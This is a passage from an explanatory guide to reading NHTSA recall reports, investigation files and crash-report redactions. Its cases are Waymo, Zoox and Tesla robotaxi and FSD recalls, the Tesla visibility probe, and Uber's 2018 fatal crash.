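Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had put mitigations in place, and restricted it again on May 19, the day after the Bay Area events. With the school buses, it had let the cars keep repeating a known behaviour while it prepared the fix. The freeway restrictions make it harder to argue that Waymo had accepted the cars' behaviour on freeways.

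### Comparing the June and July versions

A manufacturer can refile a recall report with new details. Waymo refiled the freeway report on July 2 with the same defect description and chronology but a much fuller account of the remedy.

| Field | June 17 version | July 2 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Empty | Empty |
| How the remedy differs | It "will enhance" performance in and around freeway construction zones | It improves recognition of the zones, changes how the car ranks them, and slows the car when it may be inside one |
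| Progress | Waymo will update the report once it has deployed a remedy | All driverless vehicles had the new software by June 29 |

In the June version, Waymo mentioned the software's ranking of freeway hazards only as half of an "and/or". In the July version, it wrote that the software would "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". The July version is the best evidence for the ranking because it shows that Waymo had changed it, and so had treated it as a real part of the problem.

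A reader should therefore look for every version of a recall report and compare the remedy fields. The submission date printed on the form can also mislead, because it may belong to a later version. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives June 12 as the date of Waymo's report, five days before the date on the June version. The letter's date is safer for checking whether a company met its deadline. Waymo decided on the recall on June 8, so a June 12 report met the deadline.

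The same letter is a poor guide to the reason for the recall. NHTSA wrote that the software may allow a car to enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, but did not mention the priorities. Based on that summary alone, the recall would be classified as "outcome only" instead of "stated priority".

Waymo's public statement was even vaguer. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported on June 18 that the company told Reuters it had "identified an area of improvement regarding performance around freeway construction zones". By then Waymo had already described the wrong priority in its filing, so it had given the regulator a reason that it left out of its press statement, as it did with the school buses.

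### The flood recall: outcome only

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal reported that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. The car in the April 20 incident detected such flooding and "proceeded at reduced speed", and Waymo gave no reason for this behavior.

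The description rules out the simplest explanation, that the car failed to detect the water, but leaves several others. Slowing without stopping may have been a design decision, if an engineer wrote a rule to slow down and drive on because stopping on a fast road can cause a collision from behind. It may have been learned behaviour, if the software picked it up from recordings of human drivers, who often slow for standing water on fast roads without stopping. Or it may have been a malfunction, if the car was supposed to stop but misjudged the depth or braked too late.

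In the flood report, Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads. This suggests that its cars responded differently on slower ones, which makes a deliberate threshold plausible. The report falls in the lowest grade even though it contains a fairly strong hint of a choice. Waymo disclosed more in the freeway report, but the behaviour looks less like something anyone wanted.

The interim remedy does not show whether the behavior was a choice or a malfunction, because it did not change how a car responds to water. Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy, and an amended report describing that remedy could reveal much more. For example, if Waymo changed a speed threshold, someone had probably chosen the old one.

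In its May 11 letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because Waymo had not described the final remedy. The agency did not object to the empty cause field, since the regulation does not require companies to state a cause. Its summary also omits that the car had detected the water, which makes the event look more like a failure to detect it.

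### Two more Waymo recalls

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, 2026. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Recall 26E-086 concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the recall to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy.

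These 11 incidents happened after Waymo told NHTSA that its new software would rank construction zones more appropriately. The new ranking may not have been enough, or the cars may still have failed to recognise some closures. Waymo has publicly described only the outcome.

The other November recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

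Robotaxi developers must decide how long an officer's instruction to wait stays in force once the car can no longer see the officer. Waymo may have chosen too short a time, or the car may have lost track of the officer. Waymo's public description fits either explanation.

### Recalls by Zoox and Tesla

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* described the defect as crossing the lane line "unnecessarily at or near intersections". The word "unnecessarily" implies that crossing is sometimes necessary, so the software presumably allows it under certain conditions, which the description does not list. TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (2025) adds that some cars blocked crosswalks and that the company knew of no collisions. NHTSA's summary, reproduced in *Ads software error may cause vehicle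 to cross center line*, more bluntly describes cars driving into the path of oncoming traffic or stopping in front of it. That title calls the problem a software error, but "unnecessarily" could equally describe a rule that was too permissive.

Two other Zoox recalls point more clearly to a malfunction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles. According to the summary in *Ads software error may cause crash*, the software could make "an inaccurate prediction" when another vehicle approached slowly from the side and stopped. This looks like a malfunction because no developer would choose to make wrong predictions. In July 2026 the company recalled 105 vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, especially at emergency scenes. The July 8 and July 16 versions of Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describe the same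 defect, but the later one moves the end of the affected period from July 8 to July 15. The smoke recall is slightly less clearly a malfunction, since Zoox may never have built the software to look for smoke.

In February 2023, Tesla's recall 23V-085 covered 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. NHTSA had found in its own tests that the cars could go straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection on a yellow light without due caution, respond too little to changes in the speed limit, and fail to stop completely at stop signs. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reported that the agency asked for the recall on January 25. Tesla agreed on February 7 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

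Two Tesla recalls, a year apart, cover incomplete stops. In 2022, Tesla filed the exact conditions under which it had designed its cars to roll through stop signs. Its 2023 filing listed incomplete stops among other behaviors and did not describe any design behind them. Tesla had disabled the rolling-stop feature by then, so the later cases may have come from training or from some other part of the software.

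### The recalls graded

The table grades nine recalls. Its last column gives the source for each grade, because a summary or a news article can leave out wording that would change the grade.

| Recall | Vehicles | Behaviour | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo 25E-084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Stated design | Recall report |
| Waymo 26E-035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Stated priority | Recall report, two versions |
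| Waymo 26E-026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Outcome only | Recall report |
| Waymo 26E-086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Outcome only | News articles |
| Waymo hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer | Outcome only | News articles |
| Zoox 25E-090, December 2025 | 332 | Crossed the lane line unnecessarily | Outcome only | Defect description |
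| Tesla 23V-085, February 2023 | 362,758 | Broke traffic rules at intersections and exceeded speed limits | Outcome only | News article |
| Zoox 25E-029, April 2025 | 270 | Mispredicted another vehicle | None: failed prediction | NHTSA's summary |
| Zoox 26E-044, July 2026 | 105 | Did not detect heavy smoke | None: failed detection | Defect description |

In one of the nine recalls, the company stated that the behavior was designed. In another it stated a priority, and in five it described only the outcome. In the remaining two it named a failure, which suggests a malfunction rather than a choice.

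These nine are a selection, so the counts do not show how often robotaxi companies explain themselves. The table leaves out all recalls by Cruise and Pony.ai, and Tesla's December 2023 recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system (23V-838). It also omits at least two Zoox recalls from 2025. One covered 258 vehicles and followed two incidents, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). The other, described in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, followed a San Francisco incident in which an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider.

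### Whether a ranking of goals can be learned

A recall filing may say that a driving system "prioritized avoiding hazards" even if nobody set that priority. In older software, the word would usually indicate a choice, because engineers wrote the rules and put them in order. But a system that learns from examples can come to favour one goal over another without anyone having specified it. When engineers study why such a system misbehaved, they may naturally use the same word to describe the pattern it learned.

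A mistake in perception can look like a wrong ranking. Suppose a driving system chooses between two lanes by adding up penalties. It assigns 10 points to passing close to a hazard in its own lane and 50 points to entering a closed lane, so it ranks the closure as more serious. It then multiplies the 50 by its confidence that the lane is closed. If it is only 10% confident, the penalty for changing lanes is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is less than 10, and the car drives in among the cones. An observer would conclude that the system gave more weight to the hazard than to the closure, but its ranking was sound and it had failed to recognize that the cones marked a closed lane.

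Engineers could fix this by raising the penalty for a closed lane from 50 to 200, so that even 10% confidence gives 20 points. Or they could improve the car's recognition until it is 90% sure the lane is closed, which gives 45 points. Either change would keep the car out of the lane. Waymo's July remedy included both better recognition and a new ranking, so it does not show whether the old recognition or the old ranking was at fault, or where the original numbers came from, if there were any. An engineer may have typed them in, or training may have produced something equivalent.

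The result of a fix gives some indirect evidence of whether a behaviour was written as a rule or learned. A company can delete a written rule in one release, as Tesla did with the rolling stop. Learned behaviour tends to be harder to remove, because retraining may suppress it in some situations and leave it in others. The school-bus incidents that continued after the hotfix and the closed-lane incidents that followed the freeway remedy are consistent with learned behaviour, but they could also have come from a badly written rule, an incomplete fix or a separate fault.

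For the freeway recall, it seems best to conclude that the cars behaved as if avoiding other hazards came first, and to leave open whether anyone intended this. The school-bus recall is stronger evidence that the feature was intended, because Waymo wrote that it had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. It does not establish whether the ranking was intended, because Waymo's statement that the software "reasoned that it should proceed" could describe a rule an engineer wrote or a judgement that training produced.

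Someone with the power to demand answers could settle this by asking what the criteria were, who changed them and why. NHTSA asked Waymo similar questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, 2025, a week before the date on the school-bus recall report. The agency requested the criteria by which a car or a remote worker decides whether to proceed past a stopped school bus, every relevant change to the system since March 2020 with the reasons for each, and an explanation of the software's decision-making in each incident. If Waymo's approach differed from place to place, NHTSA wanted "all reasons why the system or ODD was so designed". (The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive.) Waymo had until January 20, 2026, to reply.

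## How to read an investigation file

NHTSA's letter to Waymo about school buses belongs to an investigation file, the public set of letters, memos and summaries from one investigation. NHTSA writes most of the file, because companies often ask it to keep their answers confidential. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about design decisions from NHTSA's later questions, which it writes after reading the company's earlier answers.

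### The types of investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) gives each investigation a number. The first two letters stand for the type, and the next two digits for the year.

| Letters | Type | What the office examines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE | Preliminary evaluation | How often a reported problem happens and how dangerous it may be | PE24031, FSD in poor visibility |
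| EA | Engineering analysis | The same problem in more depth, with more data and sometimes vehicle tests | EA26002, FSD in poor visibility |
| RQ | Recall query | Whether the remedy in a recall worked | RQ24009, Tesla's Autopilot recall |
| AQ | Audit query | Whether a company followed the rules on reporting or certification | AQ25002, Tesla's crash reports |

One problem can lead to several investigations. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) concerns Teslas that struck stationary emergency vehicles while Autopilot was engaged. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022, partly to find out whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising it. Starting in October 2023, the agency met with Tesla several times to present its concerns, and Tesla filed a recall that December, according to NHTSA's *Information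 Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The agency then opened a recall query. Anyone researching Autopilot's design therefore needs the files for all three investigations as well as the recall report.

*NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. A company can recall its vehicles sooner, as Waymo did during a preliminary evaluation involving school buses.

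Audit queries usually have less to do with how a car drives. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) began an audit query because Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. The Cybercab investigation is also an audit query.

When the office upgrades an investigation, it closes the old number and opens a new one, so "closed" does not mean that the agency cleared the company. For example, the office closed PE24031 on March 18, 2026, and opened EA26002 on the same problem that day.

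### The documents and their file names

As with a recall, a reader can find the documents by searching NHTSA's website for the investigation number. The file names follow the same pattern but have different prefixes, as in INOA-EA22002-3184. The investigation's page doesn't explain the prefixes, but most are clear from the documents.

| Prefix | Document | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| INOA | Opening summary | The suspected problem, the number of vehicles and the known incidents |
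| INIM | Information request | The questions, and any facts that the agency states while asking them |
| INRL | Response from the company | Answers, if the company left any of them public |
| INRE | Extension memo | Which answers are late, and the new deadline |
| INME | Memo to the file | Often a notice that the agency has received confidential material |
| INCLA | Closing summary | What the agency found and what it will do next |

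Some files also contain an INLM (in the Autopilot file, a letter from the agency's lawyers), an INCBC (a request for confidentiality) or an INOT (other material, such as emails).

A response file may not contain the company's answers. In one INRL file from the crash-reporting audit, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asks the agency to withhold them. In an INCBC file from the visibility investigation, also titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla makes the same request for data on eight crashes. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), an INME memo, records that one of Tesla's answers has no public version. By early 2024, the page for the Autopilot engineering analysis listed 13 documents, none of them an answer from Tesla: six memos, five copies of three information requests, a letter from the agency's lawyers and an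 opening summary.

The miscellaneous files are still worth opening. One in the visibility investigation is a 2025 email to Tesla from the director of the defects office, Topka (2025), about a function that would promote FSD to drivers the car classified as drowsy. Topka objected that Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver, and asked how the company reconciled the function with that requirement. Choosing when a car should suggest FSD is a design decision, but it has little to do with fog or glare, so a reader wouldn't expect to find it in the file of a visibility investigation.

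### Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road. Tesla used to combine cameras with radar, but began dropping the radar in mid-2021. At the same time, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see properly and warn the driver. EA26002 is about whether that software works.

NHTSA began its investigation with four crashes in October 2024. By March 2026 it had nine, one of them fatal, and the number of vehicles under investigation had grown from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the opening summary of the engineering analysis, also lists six more incidents to examine. The injury table at the top of such summaries is easy to misread. This one lists two "injury incidents" but only one injury and one death, so the fatal crash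 is probably counted as one of the two.

The closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), has the same title and most of the same text. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers included further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

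Both summaries contain a date that a recall report might have left out. On June 27, 2024, Tesla reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier, on November 28, 2023. The next day it began developing an update to the detection system. The closing summary refers to updates "made in response to known subject crashes", so the agency seems to think the two events were connected. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

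There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### Comparing the two letters to Tesla

NHTSA sent Tesla its first set of questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) and a much longer set in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Comparing them shows what caught the agency's attention between the two requests.

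| | November 5, 2024 | July 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 7 | 24 |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not fully detect poor visibility or respond to it appropriately | FSD's detection system does not notice that visibility is poor and warn the driver appropriately |
| Sensors | No request mentions radar | Tesla must explain the role of cameras and other sensors in each version from 2020 to 2026 |
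| Changes to the system | All relevant changes, with reasons | The same, with internal communications and approvals, plus questions about named updates |
| Alerts | A description of each alert | The reasons for each change to the alerts, including one made in 2024 |

The alleged defect became narrower, although the number of questions grew. NHTSA is investigating whether a car that depends on cameras can detect when they are failing and warn the driver in time, not whether Tesla was entitled to remove radar. The period from 2020 to 2026 covers the switch to cameras, so a full answer would describe how the car sensed the road before and after it.

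The agency also asked Tesla about 15 public statements by the company and Elon Musk, such as Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It asked whether each statement matched the system's capabilities "as designed" and, separately, its capabilities in testing or use. Tesla could therefore answer that it designed FSD for whiteouts but that FSD does not yet handle them, which would make its crashes in whiteouts malfunctions. If Tesla answered that it never designed FSD for whiteouts, letting drivers use it in them would be a design decision.

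### The "Radar Saves Us" document

In request 4, NHTSA asked for all material related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency wrote that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. It asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the document, and for an explanation of how the document related to any design changes.

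The title appears in square brackets throughout the letter. Companies must put such brackets around text they want kept confidential, so Tesla probably asked NHTSA to withhold even the title. The agency published it anyway, perhaps by mistake.

The letter is good evidence that the document exists, that Tesla gave it to the regulator, and that the regulator considers it relevant after having a chance to read it, but not of what the document contains. Nobody outside Tesla and the agency knows who wrote the document, when, or whether managers agreed with it. It could be a study of crashes that radar would have prevented, one engineer's argument for keeping radar, or a list of cases where radar helped, compiled by someone who then decided that cameras were better overall.

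Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* acknowledged that the document's contents are unknown but concluded that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the document's title and the agency's description. Electrek's further suggestion that the document may show Tesla knew of a safety gap and a proven fix is much more speculative. An engineer may believe that radar helps in fog without believing that cars are unsafe without it, and radar may also cause enough false braking in other conditions to make the car less safe overall.

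Musk made roughly the second argument in private messages that Electrek's editor published. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed. Ordinary radar, he wrote, added noise to the car's picture of the road. He expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with the radar then available.

Tesla announced the removal of radar in 2021, and Musk has given a reason for it. But Tesla has not disclosed the evidence it had, or how it weighed the risk in glare, fog and dust against the benefits. If request 4 succeeds, NHTSA will have much of that material, though the public may not.

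### The 2024 change to the warning

Electrek also reported that NHTSA was asking about a 2024 update that made a warning less noticeable. In request 14 of its letter, the agency confirms that the update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks for the reasons and for any studies of how the change affected safety.

The agency states this as a fact and asks only why Tesla did it. Request 14 is therefore better evidence than request 16, in which the agency asks for "any changes" that reduced false alarms in poor visibility. Tesla may have made many such changes or none. When reading an information request, it helps to separate what the agency asserts from what it only asks.

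The new colour and the missing chime are clearly design decisions, because software would not learn to make these changes on its own. Electrek described the change as "softening" the warning, which is fair, since a driver is more likely to miss a silent yellow alert than a red one with a chime. The motive is unclear. Tesla may have found that the chime went off so often that drivers ignored it, or it may have wanted to stop annoying customers. NHTSA did not specify which release made the change, or whether it was part of the update that Tesla began after reporting the fatal crash.

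How often the warning appears also depends on the choice of threshold. Suppose the detection software scores each drive from 0 to 1 for how badly the cameras are affected, and warns the driver when the score passes the threshold. In this example, glare makes 50 out of 1,000 drives dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous drives with a warning | Dangerous drives without one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
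| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 19 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 76 false alarms but leaves another 15 dangerous drives without a warning. The threshold is a design decision because someone has to choose it, whereas the scores are behaviour learned in training. Neither setting is obviously right, since drivers who hear a false alarm on every tenth drive may stop paying attention to real ones.

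These numbers are invented, but NHTSA asked Tesla for the real ones. Request 15 covers two versions of the detection software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla must give the threshold, the counts of correct and mistaken detections, and the dates of any adjustments and the reasons for them. Under request 16, Tesla must also describe what it gave up to reduce false alarms. Complete answers would show the choice, its conditions and the reasons for it, which is more than Tesla disclosed in the rolling-stop recall.

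### What followed the July letter

Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026. On August 5, the last day for requesting more time, it asked for six extra weeks on eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA agreed the next day, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those answers to September 23. The delayed answers include the material on "Radar Saves Us" (request 4), the history of changes to the system (11), the design of the alerts (13) and the trade-offs over false alarms (16). The answers on sensors since 2020 and on the yellow warning were still due in August.

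By early December, no recall, closing summary or public answer to the letter had come to light. The reason given in the extension memo, that Tesla needed more time to find and compile the documents, is plausible for requests this broad, so the memo does not show that Tesla was stalling.

### Traffic violations and selectable driving styles

The agency opened PE25012 on October 7, 2025, after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

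FSD also lets drivers choose a speed profile, much as they could earlier choose Chill, Average or Assertive. Tesla has to decide what each profile permits. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla described its "Mad Max" profile as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile. Claims Journal (2025) reported on October 24 that the agency was in contact with Tesla to gather more information about the profile.

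NHTSA sent its formal questions on December 3, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). None of the 11 requests mentions Mad Max, speed profiles or any other selectable driving style. For each incident, the agency asked for 33 details, including the software version, the map version and whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed to it or was on a free trial, but not which profile the driver had selected. The agency also requested vehicle logs. Unless the profile appears in them, the agency cannot check whether cars in a faster profile ran more red lights.

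The letter's definition of the alleged defect may explain the omission. It covers improper responses to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings", with red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings as examples. A speed limit sign is a traffic sign, so a broad reading would include speeding, but the agency did not list speeding. The agency may also have asked about Mad Max by email or in a meeting, as it sometimes did in the visibility investigation. A reader therefore can't learn from the letter how Tesla designed the profiles, or conclude from it that the agency lost interest in them.

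NHTSA did ask about other design decisions. It asked what FSD does when its map and cameras disagree, which amounts to asking which one Tesla ranked higher. The answer could matter for an intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where several cars had problems with red lights. The agency understands that Tesla has since addressed the issue there. A fault that recurs in one place may come from a wrong map, though an unusual arrangement of traffic lights could also cause it. The agency also asked how Tesla decides when to drop the "beta" label from a feature, and how it justifies releasing beta features on public roads.

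Tesla's original deadline for answering NHTSA's information request was January 19, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) granted a first partial extension on January 15, and the agency granted more on February 20, March 4 and March 20, when Tesla still had not finished answering.

### Uber's 2018 crash: a file that explained the decision

Uber faced the same conflict between false alarms and missed dangers when testing self-driving cars, and the public record shows how it chose. On March 18, 2018, one of its test cars, with an operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, published its final report in November 2019.

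The Board found that Uber had designed the software to wait one second when it detected an emergency, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software suppressed the planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

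| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car first detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software changed the classification several times and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an imminent collision, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow |
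| Impact | The car was travelling at 39 mph |

At 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when the delay began, a car covers about 19 metres in a second. Uber had also decided what the car would do after the delay. It would brake as hard as the software allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would alert the operator and slow gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

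The crash involved both malfunctions and design decisions. The software malfunctioned by never classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. The delay worked as Uber intended. The Board did not treat the delay as the main cause of the crash. It identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

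The Board was less precise in its preliminary report of May 2018, where it wrote that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, in order to reduce erratic behaviour. A reader of that report alone would have learned that Uber had made a choice, but not that it involved a one-second delay or what happened afterwards.

The main reason this file contained so much more than NHTSA's files on Tesla is probably that the two agencies have different jobs. NHTSA has to decide whether to seek a recall, and it can do that without publishing the company's explanation. The Board's job is to explain crashes to the public, and it could not have explained this one without describing the delay. The Board also invites companies to take part in its investigations as "parties", so Uber's engineers helped its investigators understand the software. Federal law bars people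 who sue for damages from using the Board's reports as evidence, which may make companies more willing to cooperate.

Uber also had less to protect than Tesla. After the crash it stopped using the delay, so the report described an abandoned design. Tesla is still selling FSD, and any threshold it disclosed could help competitors and people suing it. The Board also had only one crash to explain, and it involved a test car that recorded a great deal of data.

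The Board took 20 months to produce its final report, and NHTSA's visibility investigation has already lasted longer than that. But the Board investigates few road crashes, so it will never examine most design decisions. When it does investigate, its public docket (the factual reports and evidence behind the final report) is worth checking alongside NHTSA's file. The Board's investigation of Waymo's school-bus incidents in Austin may eventually show whether anyone chose the ranking that Waymo left unexplained in its recall report.

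## How to deal with redactions and confidentiality claims

NHTSA has received many answers from Tesla about FSD, but few of them are public. A company that wants the agency to withhold something must claim that it is confidential business information, meaning material too commercially sensitive to publish. Once the company makes this claim, NHTSA keeps the material secret until its chief counsel decides whether to accept it. Crash reports under the Standing General Order are the clearest example because every company fills in the same form, so outsiders can compare what each one hides.

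### Which crashes companies report

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named in it. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* counts 106 of them, including carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and robotaxi operators. A company must report a crash once it has "notice" from any source, such as the car's data, a customer's complaint or a news article, even if it has not verified the facts. This duty covers only crashes in which the driving system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it.

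The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). They are stricter for automated driving, such as Waymo's robotaxis, than for driver assistance, such as FSD in customers' cars.

| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
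| A vehicle needed towing | No report for this reason alone | Report within five days |
| Only property damage | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| First reports that NHTSA expects each year | 3,704 | 5,425 |

These rules took effect on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. They also had to report every automated-driving crash, however minor, and driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA said the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. The change affects comparisons of crash counts over time, because a fall in reports after June 2025 may only reflect the narrower rules.

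The order runs until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes it. In its renewal notice of May 26, 2026, NHTSA responded to 14 public comments and left the order unchanged. The agency also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

### What a crash report reveals

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, each report identifies the company and the vehicle model, and describes the road, the crash and what the car hit. To protect privacy, the agency removes the day of the month and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number (VIN). An updated report keeps its original number but gets a new version number, so readers can compare versions, as they can with Waymo's refiled freeway recall.

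Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was within its operational design domain
- the narrative, a free-text description of the crash

NHTSA decided in advance that nothing else on the form can be confidential business information, because police reports and public crash databases contain the same kind of facts.

Those three fields are also the most useful for finding a design decision. The version lets a reader connect a crash with release notes or a recall. The answer about the operational design domain shows whether the company meant the system to work in the place and conditions of the crash. The narrative is the only field where a company can explain what the software did and why. Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect more detail, such as the timing of traffic signals, and NHTSA replied that a company can put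 anything relevant in the narrative. But the company can then ask the agency to withhold what it writes there.

To withhold part of a narrative, the company types brackets around it, and the public version shows a redaction marker in its place. NHTSA asks companies to bracket only the specific information that needs protecting. Suppose the maker of the delivery robot wrote: "The robot detected no vehicle within 40 metres and entered the crossing on red. A cyclist then hit its left side." If the company bracketed only "within 40 metres", the public would still learn that the robot was designed to cross on red when it detected no vehicle. If it bracketed both sentences, the public would learn only what was in the other fields, such as that the robot and a cyclist collided. Even the narrow redaction would hide the threshold, which people need in order to debate whether the rule was safe.

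### How much Tesla withholds

Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash reports. Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 of these crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, so outsiders can read roughly four of its narratives. It also withholds the software version and the operational design domain in virtually all of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of their narratives.

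Lambert's article, published by the news site Electrek on September 1, 2026, gives the same percentage for every year since 2019, so Tesla does not seem to have changed its practice in 2026. (The order dates only from 2021, so the earliest crashes are presumably ones that Tesla learned of later.)

The 99.9% figure does not cover driverless cars, whose crashes are in a separate spreadsheet. Waymo and Zoox have generally left their narratives readable there, apart from personal details. Anyone can check this by filtering the spreadsheet by company and counting the narratives that consist only of the redaction marker. Counting every narrative that contains the marker would treat a company that hid one number like a company that hid the whole account.

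### Matching redacted reports to known crashes

Electrek's Lambert has tried to recover some of what Tesla withholds by matching the company's reports with fatal crashes that local newspapers covered as ordinary accidents. The public fields include the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed before the crash, and time in UTC. Lambert converts the time to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome also match.

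Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two of the matches:

| | Florida | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 6, 2025, about 9:25 pm | October 31, 2025, just after 3 am |
| Place | Interstate 4, Seminole County | Loop 202, Mesa |
| Car | 2020 Model 3 | 2020 Model 3 |
| What happened | A lorry clipped the stationary car and pushed it into a second lorry | A pickup truck hit the stationary car from behind |
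| Outcome | The driver died | The driver died |

The Florida crash happened at 9:25 pm local time on October 6, which is 1:25 am UTC on October 7. A reader who forgot to convert from UTC would look for an early-morning accident and miss this one.

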